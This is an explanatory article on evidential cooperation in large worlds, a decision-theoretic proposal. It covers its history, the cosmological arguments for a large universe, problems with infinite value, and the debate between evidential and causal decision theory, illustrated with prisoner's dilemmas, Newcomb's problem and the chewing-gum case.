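# Evidential cooperation in large worlds

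## What is evidential cooperation in large worlds?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. It concerns agents who reason in similar ways but live too far apart to communicate or otherwise affect one another. Supporters argue that such an agent should act on a compromise among the values of all these agents rather than on her own values alone, because her doing so is evidence that the others do the same, which would further her values elsewhere. Oesterheld (2017) first set out the idea in full in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). He himself called it an extraordinary claim that a few ideas from physics and decision theory, each with little practical import on its own, would together change what it takes to do the most good.

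### The donation game

The argument is easiest to see in a small game, which Oesterheld simplified from one that Hofstadter played with twenty friends and describes in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. A player who answers C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen. A player who answers D adds $5 to her own. They play only once, and each cares only about her own bank balance.

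Suppose that k of the other nineteen players send C. Then a player gets 2k dollars if she sends C as well, and 2k + 5 dollars if she sends D. The extreme cases look like this:

| Your choice | All the others send C | All the others send D |
|---|---|---|
| C | $38 | $0 |
| D | $43 | $5 |

D pays $5 more whatever k is. Game theorists call such an option dominant, and on the textbook analysis every player should choose it. But if all twenty do, each gets $5, when each could have had $38. The classic two-person game with this structure is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

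If the other nineteen players were atom-for-atom copies of you, each reading the letter in an identical room, you would still have no influence over them. But if all twenty of you decided deterministically, you would all make the same choice, so the outcomes worth $43 and $0 could not occur. You would get $38 if you sent C and $5 if you sent D. D would still be dominant, since it pays more for any fixed k, but you would no longer have a reason to hold k fixed when comparing the two options.

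Few people will ever play against exact copies, so it matters how far the argument for cooperating holds when the players differ. Small differences, such as a forgotten childhood memory, skill at basketball, or the typeface of the letter, seem harmless because they don't affect how the players think about the game. As the differences grow and start to affect the players' reasoning, your choice becomes weaker evidence about theirs, though it may still be some evidence. The correlation between choices is how much more probable another player's cooperation is given that you cooperate than given that you defect. Suppose you think each other player has a 60% chance of sending C if you send C, and a 40% chance if you send D. The correlation is then 0.2. Sending C leads you to expect 3.8 more cooperators among the nineteen other players, worth $7.60 to you, which is more than the $5 you give up.

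Correlation in this sense is a property of a reasoner's beliefs. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents made the same choice every time, a statistician would find no correlation in the record, because it would contain no variation. The question is what you should believe about the others, before you decide, supposing you choose one option or the other.

Decision theorists disagree about whether such a belief is a reason to act. Their theories compare acts by expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the right act is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on your choosing it, so what your choice indicates about the other players counts. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the right act is the one whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Your letter has no effect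 on anybody else's, so under CDT, D is right even against copies. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists functional decision theory, a more recent rival, and some variants of CDT as other ways to reach cooperation between identical agents.

Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" for cooperating in a one-shot dilemma because similar reasoners will reach the same decision. In one version of the letter, the players learn that they are all highly rational. If the problem has a single rational answer, they will all find it, so each can ask which answer she would like everyone to find. In the other version, they learn only that they think alike about odd problems of this kind. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, because no authority certifies that everyone is rational outside a thought experiment.

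He also writes that, even if he received such a letter, he would not treat his decision as determining the others' with near certainty. People on Earth usually have plenty of other evidence about one another, from past behaviour or a rough grasp of human psychology, so one's own choice adds little. Superrationality alone therefore gives hardly any practical guidance in ordinary life.

### From twenty players to a large world

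The universe may be far bigger than the part we can see. A large world is any universe or multiverse that contains very many agents who cannot causally affect one another. A single, spatially infinite universe would qualify, as would the many branches of quantum mechanics on some interpretations. Among so many agents, some probably reason very much as we do, and we have no information about their decisions beyond that similarity.

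An agent can benefit others she can never reach, because many people care about what happens in places they will never see, and she can shape her own surroundings to contain what they value. Oesterheld illustrates this with a pair of agents. One is a suffering reducer, who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering. Little of it is left in her region. She can keep working to reduce what remains, which adds 1 to her own utility and to that of other suffering reducers. Or she can use the same effort to build a society whose members live happily, make interesting art, do science and treat each other well. That does nothing for her own values, but it adds 100 to the utility of agents elsewhere who care about such things.

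Far away lives an agent who cares mainly about art and about the world's being interesting. Her world is already full of interest, and further effort there yields little. It also holds many beings who lead wretched lives: people in wars and in loneliness (both good material for art), wild animals, victims of blood sports. She could relieve much of this at small cost to what she cares about. If the same numbers hold for her, the two agents face the following payoffs, with the suffering reducer's first:

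| | Art lover serves her own values | Art lover serves others' values |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering reducer serves her own values | 1 and 1 | 101 and 0 |
| Suffering reducer serves others' values | 0 and 101 | 100 and 100 |

This is the donation game with two players. Serving one's own values is dominant, but if both agents do it, each gets 1 instead of the 100 she would get if both cooperated. Each agent's gain from trade is the difference, 99, between what her values get when all parties cooperate and what they get when all act on their own values. If the two think about such problems in the same way, the suffering reducer's decision to build the happy society makes it more likely, as far as she can tell, that the art lover is relieving suffering.

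From here on, "cooperating" means acting on the compromise among all cooperators' values, and "defecting" means acting only on one's own values. Defecting in this sense doesn't require malice, and most conscientious altruists do it every day.

Comparing the figures 1 and 100 across agents assumes that their utilities can be measured on the same scale. Whether they can is a difficult question, and Oesterheld assumes it only provisionally. The example depends little on this assumption, because each agent only has to prefer, by her own standard, the bottom right cell to the top left one. The assumption matters more when there are many parties and many possible compromises to choose from.

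### The argument in premises

Laid out step by step, the case for ECL rests on six claims.

1. **A large world.** There are very many agents beyond our causal reach.
2. **Correlated agents.** Some of them decide in ways so similar to ours that our choice whether to cooperate is evidence about theirs.
3. **Different values.** Some of these correlated agents have values that differ from ours.
4. **Concern for distant regions.** We and they care about what happens in regions that we cannot affect.
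5. **Cheap help.** We and they sometimes have the chance to benefit other values at a cost to our own that is small next to the benefit.
6. **Evidence counts.** The correct decision theory gives weight to what an act indicates about the acts of others, even where it has no effect on them.

If all six hold, and the correlations and gains are large enough, then cooperating has a higher expected value than defecting by our own values. This conclusion does not depend on any prior duty to be generous, and the suffering reducer who builds the happy society does so to reduce suffering.

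The argument needs each of these premises. If the world is not large, the only candidates for cooperation are a handful of agents on Earth, and we know too much about them. If nobody's choice is correlated with ours, the dominance reasoning still holds. Correlated agents who shared our values exactly would do what we want anyway, so there would be nothing to trade, although they might still have to coordinate. An agent who cares only about her own family or planet gains nothing when distant agents promote her values where they live, but on most consequentialist views, which judge acts by their outcomes, suffering is equally bad wherever it occurs. Whether agents can help each other while giving up little of what they value depends on facts about resources, such as the diminishing returns that left the suffering reducer with little still to do for her own cause. A committed causal decision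 theorist can accept the first five premises and still decline to cooperate.

The argument is most open to question where it combines the second and third premises, which require the agents to decide as we do but want different things. These requirements seem compatible, since a taste for art does not seem to determine what a person thinks about the prisoner's dilemma. But Lukas Gloor urges caution in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an introduction he wrote in 2017 for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering. He considers it far from trivial that one's own decision can stand in for those of agents with other goals, and not just for those of identical twins. He adds that it is unclear whether the idea has any consequences for action.

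Gloor also points out that if the premises are true, correlated agents mirror even the decision to ignore the argument and carry on as before, so anyone who defects should expect more defection elsewhere. Ignoring the argument because it seems too speculative is therefore a safe default only for someone who already has reason to think that one of the premises is false.

The six premises don't determine what the compromise should be or how much weight each party's values should get. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions.

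### Where the idea came from

The decision-theoretic half of the argument is much older than the cosmological half. Anatol Rapoport tentatively suggested a version of it in 1966. In 1977 and again in 1985, the philosopher Lawrence H. Davis argued that, under certain conditions, cooperation is rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because the players' situations are symmetrical. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) discusses his reasoning.

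Hofstadter tested this in 1983 for his column in *Scientific American*. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, with that choice applying against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If the choices differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore have earned $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would have earned $95.

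Fourteen people defected and six cooperated, which paid the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter was dismayed, having expected most to cooperate. Most of his friends reasoned from dominance, since defecting pays more whatever the others do. Sidney Nagel kept returning to the thought that his choice would not affect anybody else's. Scott Buresh came closer to the reasoning Hofstadter wanted. He treated his own mind as a sample of everyone's, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven players would cooperate. But he then calculated that his best reply was to defect. As Hofstadter remarks, defecting would have been the best reply to any number of cooperators, because the calculation treats the others' choices as independent of one's own.

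The C's were no better as evidence of superrationality, since Hofstadter himself judged that the players chose C for the wrong reasons. One cooperator had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter later wished that his letter had stressed how rational all the players were, so we can infer little from the result about what people would do with that assurance. The result does suggest that even very clever people will not reach the superrational answer from a bare description of the game.

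However, the early choices were a good guide to the rest, even though nobody's choice had influenced anybody else's. Of the first seven choices Hofstadter reports, five were to defect and two were to cooperate. He asks whether anyone would dare to project from them a final count of about fourteen to six, which was the exact result. He compares this to two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 and both get 39 without communicating. The comparison is generous to his case, since long division has one right answer and his friends could not agree that the dilemma had any. Learning from seven other people's decisions is also different from learning from one's own. Still, the comparison shows that separate minds can be informative about each other without anything mysterious going on.

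*Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (Leslie 1991) applies this idea to a deterministic universe with perfect mirror symmetry, in which Leslie meets his own double. When he throws a stone and kills a bird, he ensures that his double does the same, without causing it. He calls this "quasi-causation" and argues that it is as good as ordinary causation for getting birds killed. Imperfect replicas allow a weaker kind, and other people are imperfect replicas of us, so a Democrat who gets out of bed to vote may quasi-cause ten, a hundred or a thousand others to vote too.

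Leslie notes that some of the people who resemble him in their readiness to vote will be Republicans, who want the opposite result. He counts this as a disappointment because it cancels part of the benefit. ECL makes use of the same fact. If agents with opposed aims tend to make the same kind of choice, each has a reason to pick the kind that serves both. Leslie did not extend his argument to this kind of trade between values.

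Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) contained the most thorough treatment of superrationality up to that time, according to Oesterheld, who drew on it heavily. Drescher also discussed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but he did not connect the two subjects. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) includes a short passage on distinct agents who never interact. Armstrong says that two evidential decision makers can cooperate if they think they will probably reach the same decision, but that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who will not reciprocate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closest to anticipating evidential cooperation in large worlds when he suggested in passing in 2014 that building our AI systems to be open to trade with other civilisations might raise the probability that those civilisations would do the same.

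Oesterheld arrived at the full idea after a conversation with Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse, and published his paper of about a hundred pages in August 2017. Gloor's introduction followed later that year. Treutlein wrote the first version of a game-theoretic model in 2018 and revised it heavily in 2023. By then, "evidential cooperation in large worlds" had replaced the older name, which included the word "multiverse". That word had misled readers who took it to mean something more exotic than a very big universe. Lukas Finnveden also published a series of essays in 2023 on what ECL might imply, several of them about cooperation with distant AI systems.

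The literature is still small, and much of it comes from a few people who know one another. Researchers at CLR and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute, did part of the work. CLR notes in its *Overview* of writings on the subject, which runs to 2025, that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

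## Is the universe large enough for it?

ECL requires a world with many agents who reason much as we do but whom we can't influence or observe. They don't have to be exact duplicates of us, and duplicates would have nothing to trade with us because they would share our values. The world doesn't have to be infinite either, but the number of agents needed depends on how strongly their choices correlate with ours.

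Physicists and philosophers have proposed several kinds of world that might be large enough. The most widely accepted is a single space extending far beyond what we can see. More speculative are the endless "bubbles" of inflationary cosmology, the branches of quantum mechanics, and a multiverse of all mathematical structures. *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (Tegmark, 2009) stresses that parallel universes are predictions of certain theories, not a theory in themselves. How seriously to take each kind of world therefore depends on the support for the theory that predicts it.

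### A space larger than we can see

The most distant objects we can see are about 4 × 10^26 metres away. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, argues that space full of galaxies continues well past that point, because matter is spread so evenly on large scales. The mass inside randomly placed spheres varies by about 100% when their radius is 3 × 10^23 metres, by about 1% at 10^25 metres, and by roughly one part in 100,000 when they are nearly as large as the observable region. A limited region of matter surrounded by empty space would look like this only if its edge happened to lie just beyond what we can see.

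How much more space there is depends on its shape. In general relativity, a uniform space can be closed, flat or open. A closed space curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere and has a finite volume. Flat and open spaces are infinite in their simplest forms. Cosmologists describe the curvature of space with the parameter Ω_K, which is negative for a closed space, zero for a flat one and positive for an open one.

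The tightest measurements of the universe's curvature combine the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light we can detect, with maps of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) gives Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which is about two standard deviations from flat, on the open side. Forero-Sánchez, Gil-Marín and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, found 0.0028 ± 0.0011 from a related set of DESI data. But they note that the preference for an open universe weakens under a different statistical treatment of the CMB. When they allowed dark energy to change over time, their estimate fell to 0.0001, with an error of about 0.0016.

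Other methods give less consistent results. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, left out the CMB and compared the distances of supernovae with the expansion rate. Their main curvature estimates lie between 0.22 and 0.33, also about two standard deviations from flat. These values have the same sign as the ones that use the CMB but are roughly a hundred times larger, and for one of the three supernova samples the sign flipped when they dropped the nearer supernovae. Some earlier analyses of data from the Planck satellite alone had favoured a closed universe at more than three standard deviations, according to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), which also lists several other surveys that are compatible with flatness. On the tightest measurements, space is flat to within a fraction of a percent, but nobody knows whether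 it is exactly flat, slightly open or slightly closed.

Near-flatness is not enough to show that space is infinite. A small patch of a large sphere looks flat, and no measurement with a margin of error can distinguish perfect flatness from a very slight closed curvature. Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025), in *It's All Ok*, calculate that an Ω_K of 0.0023 corresponds to a radius of curvature about seven times the distance to the source of the CMB. If space had that much curvature but were closed, its total volume would be only about 1,500 times that of the region we can see. A flat space can also be finite if it wraps around, so that a traveller moving in a straight line eventually returns to the start. Tegmark reports that the CMB shows no sign of this, but a loop much larger than the observable region would leave no trace there. All these measurements cover only our own region, so applying them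 to the whole of space is an extrapolation.

The extrapolation is natural, and in 2003 Tegmark described infinite space as the simplest and most popular model. Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, are more suspicious, because better theories have repeatedly removed infinities from physics. The precedent is weak, since most of those infinities were quantities that diverged in a calculation, and an infinite space is not an error of that kind. However, it is a fair reminder that nobody has observed an infinite space or could do so.

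### Bubbles, branches and mathematical worlds

Inflation is a hypothetical burst of rapid expansion in the first moments of the universe. It would explain why space is nearly flat and why opposite sides of the sky have almost the same temperature. In most models, quantum fluctuations make inflation end at different times in different places, and the regions still inflating grow faster than they stop inflating, so new bubbles of ordinary space keep forming forever. *Many worlds in one* (Garriga and Vilenkin, 2001) describes this process, known as eternal inflation. Each bubble starts out small when seen from outside but is infinite from the inside, because what its inhabitants regard as a single moment stretches along a boundary that grows forever.

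If this is right, there are infinitely many agents for two separate reasons. The evidence is indirect, since we can't see other bubbles, and it supports the claim that inflation happened much more strongly than the claim that it never stops. Curvature offers a partial test. Chen and Zaldarriaga write that a closed universe would be hard to reconcile with inflation, while an open one with Ω_K above 0.0001 would rule out "slow-roll" eternal inflation, in which fluctuations in a slowly changing field keep the process going. Such an open universe would still allow bubbles that form by a sudden quantum transition. The current DESI value is about twenty times that threshold. If this hint of an open universe held up, it would strengthen the case for infinite space but rule out one of the main mechanisms for producing infinitely many bubbles.

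The third route doesn't depend on the size of space at all. Quantum mechanics describes a system by a wave function, which usually contains several possible outcomes at once, and textbooks add a rule that measurement picks out one of them. Hugh Everett proposed dropping this rule. Every outcome then occurs, each in its own branch, and the branches soon stop affecting one another. Tegmark argues that this is the mathematically simplest version of the theory and that experiments have confirmed decoherence, the process that isolates the branches. But Garriga and Vilenkin point out that no direct test can establish that the other branches exist. Oesterheld cites informal polls of physicists, taken between 1991 and 2006, in which support for Everett's view ranged from 10% to 50%. (The view also gives causal decision theorists a limited reason of their own to cooperate, because a person's future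 branches lie within her causal influence.)

Tegmark's own proposal, in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), is the most extravagant. It includes universes governed by every other set of fundamental equations, because he holds that whatever exists mathematically also exists physically. In support, he cites the success of mathematics in physics and argues that the proposal would explain why our universe has these laws and not others. No observation supports it specifically. It is also hard to act on, for a reason Oesterheld raises about "modal realism", the related view that all possible worlds are real. If everything that can happen does happen somewhere, it will do so whatever we choose, and no action seems better than any other. The proposal may therefore be the least useful to ECL, even though it supplies the most agents.

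An infinite space raises a milder form of the same worry, because some agents just like you will cooperate in it and others will defect. But one group can be more common than the other, and your choice is evidence about the proportion. In a multiverse of all mathematical structures, proportions would make sense only with a rule for weighting the structures, and there is no agreed rule.

### Does every history recur?

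An infinite space might contain whole regions like ours, not only similar reasoners. Ellis and Brundrit argued in 1979 that if the universe is infinite and roughly uniform, some regions should have histories very similar to ours. Garriga and Vilenkin went further, arguing that some should have histories identical to ours.

Garriga and Vilenkin consider a region the size of our observable universe, from when the universe became transparent until today. They divide it into cells of space and time, and describe each cell by sorting quantities such as energy and charge into a finite number of ranges. Classical physics would allow ever finer descriptions, but in quantum mechanics, histories described too finely interfere with one another and no longer count as separate. If there are N_c cells and N_b possible entries for each, the number of possible histories is N_b^(N_c). They put the upper limit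 on this number at about e^(10^244), which is finite.

An infinite space holds infinitely many such regions. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* argues that if the regions develop independently, and each possible history has some chance of occurring in any of them, then with probability 1 every history occurs infinitely often. An exception is conceivable but has probability zero, like getting only ten heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses.

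Tegmark estimates how far away the repetitions are. At temperatures below 10^8 kelvin, a volume the size of the observable universe has room for about 10^115 protons. Each place can be full or empty, so there are 2^(10^115) arrangements, and we would expect to search about that many regions before finding a match. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the distance to the nearest identical region, in radii of the observable universe, should be about the cube root of that number. This comes to roughly 10^(10^115) metres (taking a cube root or changing the units makes hardly any difference to numbers this large). He puts the nearest copy of you at 10^(10^29) metres, but thinks it is probably much closer, because planet formation and evolution make people far more likely than a random shuffle of particles would.

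Garriga and Vilenkin say that their argument is far from a rigorous proof. It assumes infinite space, a random and uniform distribution of starting conditions, and a finite number of distinguishable histories. Soler Gil and Alfonseca dispute the last assumption in particular. They object that there is no evidence for space coming in discrete cells. They also argue that every history passed through the unlimited densities of the big bang, and that the number of possible histories may keep growing as the universe expands.

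Garriga and Vilenkin's set-up avoids much of this. Their histories begin well after the big bang and stop at the present, so neither the initial densities nor endless future expansion affects the count. They also give a second argument for finiteness, which doesn't involve cells and relies on a conjectured limit on the entropy of any finite region. However, they count histories that differ only where densities are extreme, such as inside black holes, as the same history, and a critic can reasonably reject that choice.

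Soler Gil and Alfonseca dispute Ellis and Brundrit's argument, which uses classical physics. They argue that the possible histories outnumber the planets even if both are infinite, so every planet could have a unique history. This is a good reason to doubt exact repetition in a classical universe. It is a weaker reason to doubt that similar histories occur, because a range of histories can have a positive probability even if each exact history in it has probability zero.

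ECL does not require exact repetition. It only needs each region to have some fixed chance, however small, of producing agents who reason about such dilemmas roughly as we do. Ellis and Brundrit assumed that a slight change in average temperature or density would not reduce the probability of life to zero. That assumption may be too strong for one particular life history, but it is much safer for a category as broad as "beings who have thought about the prisoner's dilemma".

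### If life is extremely rare

If space is infinite, the rarity of civilisations only increases the distance between them, which doesn't matter for ECL because the agents exchange no signals. If space is finite, rarity could leave us with no one to cooperate with. Tegmark estimates that the observable region alone contains at least 10^20 habitable planets. The closed universe described above has 1,500 times the volume we can see. If reasoners like us arise on one habitable planet in 10^20, it would hold about 1,500 such civilisations on Tegmark's minimum figure. If they arise on one in 10^30, we are almost certainly alone in it.

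A closed universe could be much larger than that. Its volume grows a thousandfold each time the size of Ω_K falls by a factor of a hundred, and *SPT-3G D1* (2025) notes that inflation should leave a curvature far too small for current instruments to detect. But there is also no limit to how rare life could be. Our own existence doesn't settle how rare it is, because any observer who asks will be on an inhabited planet, however unusual such planets are. Someone who believes that space is finite and that life is extraordinarily rare can therefore coherently reject the premise.

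She would also have to reject Everett's view. A branch that split from ours after humans evolved contains humans, however unlikely life was to begin with. If Everett is right and life is rare, most other agents share much of our history, and perhaps many of our values.

### Acting on a modest credence

Oesterheld gives a reason to act as though the world is large even if we aren't sure that it is. Even if we think there is only a 50% chance that other civilisations exist, our decisions matter far more if they do, because our decisions are then linked to those of many others. We should therefore give that possibility most of the weight when deciding what to do.

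To make this concrete, let p be your credence in a large world with N correlated agents. Let g be the net gain to your values, per correlated agent, that your cooperating would lead you to expect there, and let c be what cooperation would cost you in a small world. Cooperating is then better if

p × N × g > (1 − p) × c.

With a credence of 10%, a million agents, an average gain of 0.01 and a loss of 1, the left side is 1,000 and the right side is 0.9. Even a credence of 0.1% would be enough.

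But the calculation favors cooperating only if g is positive. Some of the correlated agents share your values, and if you cooperate, you should expect more of them to divert effort from those values too. If that loss outweighed the help you could expect from agents with other values, g would be negative, and the same large N would count just as heavily against cooperating. The argument gives a reason to base the decision on what would be best in a large world, but it doesn't show that cooperation would be best there.

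With a large enough N, the reasoning also works for any hypothesis given a credence above zero, however absurd. That should worry anyone who relies on it to include the mathematical multiverse. It matters less for the more ordinary hypotheses, because the evidence for a very large space and the support for Everett's view make it hard to justify a tiny credence in all of them.

Oesterheld notes an exception. An average utilitarian, who cares about the average welfare of everyone who exists, may have more influence in a small universe, because each person makes up a larger share of the total. She may therefore have reason to act as though the universe is small. But this doesn't always follow, because the size of the universe matters less to her than the proportion of agents whose choices are correlated with hers. If that proportion is one in a thousand in a universe of any size, her decision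 is evidence about a thousandth of the population even in a vast universe, which may be a larger share than she would make up by herself in a small one.

### When the numbers are infinite

The sums above assume that N is finite. Suppose instead that there are infinitely many pairs like the suffering reducer and the art lover from the earlier example, who get 100 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they don't. The total is infinite either way, and on ordinary arithmetic neither infinity is larger than the other. If the world also contains infinite suffering, the total is an infinite good minus an infinite bad, which is undefined. An evidential decision theorist may then find that neither option has the higher expected utility.

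This problem affects anyone who cares about everything that happens in an infinite world, because adding a finite amount of good to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged. ECL differs in that one person's choice has a finite causal effect but may be linked to infinitely many other people's choices, and so to an infinite amount of value. Oesterheld describes this as a form of what Nick Bostrom calls "class action", and is unsure whether it makes the problem worse or is a step towards solving it.

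One repair is to compare densities of value, where the density is what the average value per unit of volume inside a sphere approaches as the sphere grows. If all the pairs cooperate, the density is a hundred times higher than if they all defect, so cooperation is better. In the random, uniform kind of space that Tegmark describes, the density also equals the expected value in a typical region, so the finite payoff tables still apply. ECL has an advantage here, because a choice shared by a fixed proportion of agents can change the density of an infinite world, while one person's isolated good deed cannot.

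However, moving the same happy and unhappy people to different places can change the density without making anyone's life better or worse. In an open space, a substantial share of a sphere's volume lies near its surface, however large the sphere is, so for some arrangements the choice of centre also affects the result. Separate quantum branches have no common space in which to draw a sphere.

Another option is to give less weight to regions that are further away or harder to specify, so that the total becomes finite. Equal suffering then counts unequally depending on where it happens. Discounting is an even bigger problem for ECL, because an agent who gives almost no weight to distant regions has little reason to care what anyone does there. A third approach uses hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary arithmetic so that some infinities are larger than others. This approach can rank the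 cooperative world higher, but the ranking may depend on an arbitrary choice about how to order the locations. A fourth approach counts only the effects that an agent causes, which keeps the sums finite in most cases but removes the case for ECL altogether.

Oesterheld expects a good solution to preserve most of the conclusions from the finite case. That seems reasonable for the choice between cooperating and defecting within a given world, but it is less clear for the argument from a modest credence, which relies on a larger world counting for more. If we measure value by density, an infinite world doesn't automatically outweigh a small one, and an altruist is in much the same position as the average utilitarian. Her choice then depends on what share of agents decide as she does and how many of those want something different.

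## Why would a choice count as a reason where it has no effect?

The suffering reducer who builds a happy society does not cause any distant art lover to relieve suffering in return. Whether she has a reason to build it depends on which probabilities we should use to calculate expected value.

That is the only point on which EDT and CDT differ. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues write the evidential expected value (EEV) and the causal expected value (CEV) of an act A like this:

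EEV(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

CEV(A) = Σ P(A ⇒ O) × V(O)

V(O) is the value of outcome O, and the sum is over all possible outcomes. P(O | A) is the probability of O given that you do A. P(A ⇒ O) is the probability that O would happen if you were to do A, which leaves out anything that A is evidence for but does not cause.

### A prisoner's dilemma between twins

Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against your twin for the amounts Hofstadter offered his friends: $3 each for cooperating together, $1 each for defecting together, and $5 or nothing if your choices differ. You care only about your own money, and you are 95% confident that your twin will choose as you do, whichever option you take. Under EDT:

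EEV(cooperate) = 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85

EEV(defect) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.20

So cooperating is the better choice. With these payoffs, that holds as long as you think the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Under CDT, your twin has some probability q of cooperating. Nothing you do affects it, so the same q appears in both lines:

CEV(cooperate) = 3q

CEV(defect) = 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

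Defecting is better by 1 + q dollars whatever q is, and it would be better even if you were certain that your twin would match you.

Despite its name, evidential cooperation in large worlds doesn't depend on EDT. Oesterheld lists several decision theories that support superrationality and doesn't choose among them. Under functional decision theory, you consider what would happen if your decision procedure gave one answer or the other everywhere it runs. If your twin runs it too, the only possible results are $3 and $1. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an earlier member of the same family, leads to cooperation in much the same way. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn stays within causal decision theory but adds to the causal model the state of mind that produces the act. If a common cause put you and your twin in matching states, you can't treat your twin's choice as independent of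 yours.

These theories agree about near-copies, but it is less clear how far the alternatives to EDT extend to agents who only resemble us. EDT applies to weak resemblance without change, because a conditional probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Functional decision theory gives a definite answer when two agents run the same procedure, but nobody has a precise account of what counts as running nearly the same one.

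### The case for ignoring the news

The causal theorist objects that the suffering reducer has no influence over the art lovers, who have already chosen or will choose without any input from her. Some number of them, n, will relieve suffering where they live. Whatever n is, the universe will contain less suffering if she works for her own cause than if she cooperates by building the happy society, because only her own cause has her relieving any suffering herself. Since suffering is all she cares about, a friend who shared her values and could see the whole universe would, whatever he saw, tell her to stick to her own cause.

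On this view, cooperating raises her estimate of n without raising n, so all she gains is good news. Causal theorists call this managing the news, and it does sound irrational, like avoiding a doctor's waiting room because most people who sit in one are ill.

Evidentialists accept that she can't change n. But she doesn't know n either, so she has to estimate it under each of her options. If she cooperates, then someone who reasons as she does has cooperated when faced with this problem, and that is evidence about what other such reasoners will do. Her friend's advice relies on information she doesn't have, and if she had it, she could no longer learn anything about the others from her own choice.

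Evidentialists also point out that among many pairs of twins who match 95% of the time, cooperators average $2.85 and defectors $1.20. Causal theorists reply that the cooperators were lucky to have twins who usually cooperated. Most cooperators got $3 but could have got $5 by defecting, while most defectors could not have done better.

The payoffs can't settle this, because the two sides compare different things. Evidentialists compare the payoffs of people who choose differently, while causal theorists compare what one person got with what she would have got had she chosen otherwise. The causal comparison is least convincing for exact copies, because their choices always match and so nobody in that position ever gets the $5. It is more convincing for strangers who resemble us only loosely, because their choices may well differ from ours.

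Untrained intuition doesn't clearly favour either side. Oesterheld cites experiments by Shafir and Tversky (1992) in which players of a prisoner's dilemma sometimes learned the other player's choice before making their own. When they knew the other had defected, 97% defected, and when they knew the other had cooperated, 84% did. When they didn't know, only 63% defected. A causal reasoner who would defect in either case should also defect when she doesn't know. An evidential reasoner might not, because her choice is evidence about the other player's only while she doesn't know what the other chose. But the standard explanation is that people reason badly about such cases, and Oesterheld doubts that most people have strong evidential intuitions in everyday life.

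Philosophers usually debate this question using Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a highly reliable predictor forecast that you would take only that box, and nothing if she forecast that you would take both. Evidentialists take only the opaque box, while causal theorists take both. The problem has roughly the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, with the predictor's forecast in place of the copy's choice.

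*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that included Newcomb's problem. Of the 1,071 philosophers who answered, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% favoured two, and 31% gave some other answer, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Specialists were less divided, with 21% of 48 decision theorists favouring one box and 73% favouring two, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the data.

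That group is small, but its members know the arguments best, and most of them reject the premise that evidence counts even without causation. But the minority is too large for anyone to dismiss the premise as a plain mistake.

### The chewing-gum case

A common charge against EDT is that some correlations obviously give us no reason to act. Oesterheld discusses an example of Yudkowsky's in which people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses. The gum kills some of the bacteria responsible, so it gives everyone a little protection. The death rates are:

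| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Don't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Suppose that 90% of chewers have the gene and 10% of non-chewers do. Then about 81% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 20% of non-chewers. (The overall rates in Yudkowsky's story, 90% and 10%, can't be averages of the figures in his table, since the highest death rate it lists for chewers is 89%.) Someone who put the 81% and 20% into the evidential formula would refuse the gum. But chewing would lower her risk by ten percentage points if she has the gene and by three if she doesn't, so refusing would be foolish. A critic can say that cooperating with distant strangers is foolish for the same reason.

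Oesterheld first replies that the two correlations have different sources. The gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, and its effect on the abscesses doesn't depend on what the person decides. The correlation between similar agents' choices comes from their reasoning, because they work through the same problem in the same way. He compares this to a logical connection, since a decision procedure that leads to cooperation does so wherever it runs. Under Spohn's theory or timeless decision theory, an agent can therefore chew the gum and still cooperate with her twin.

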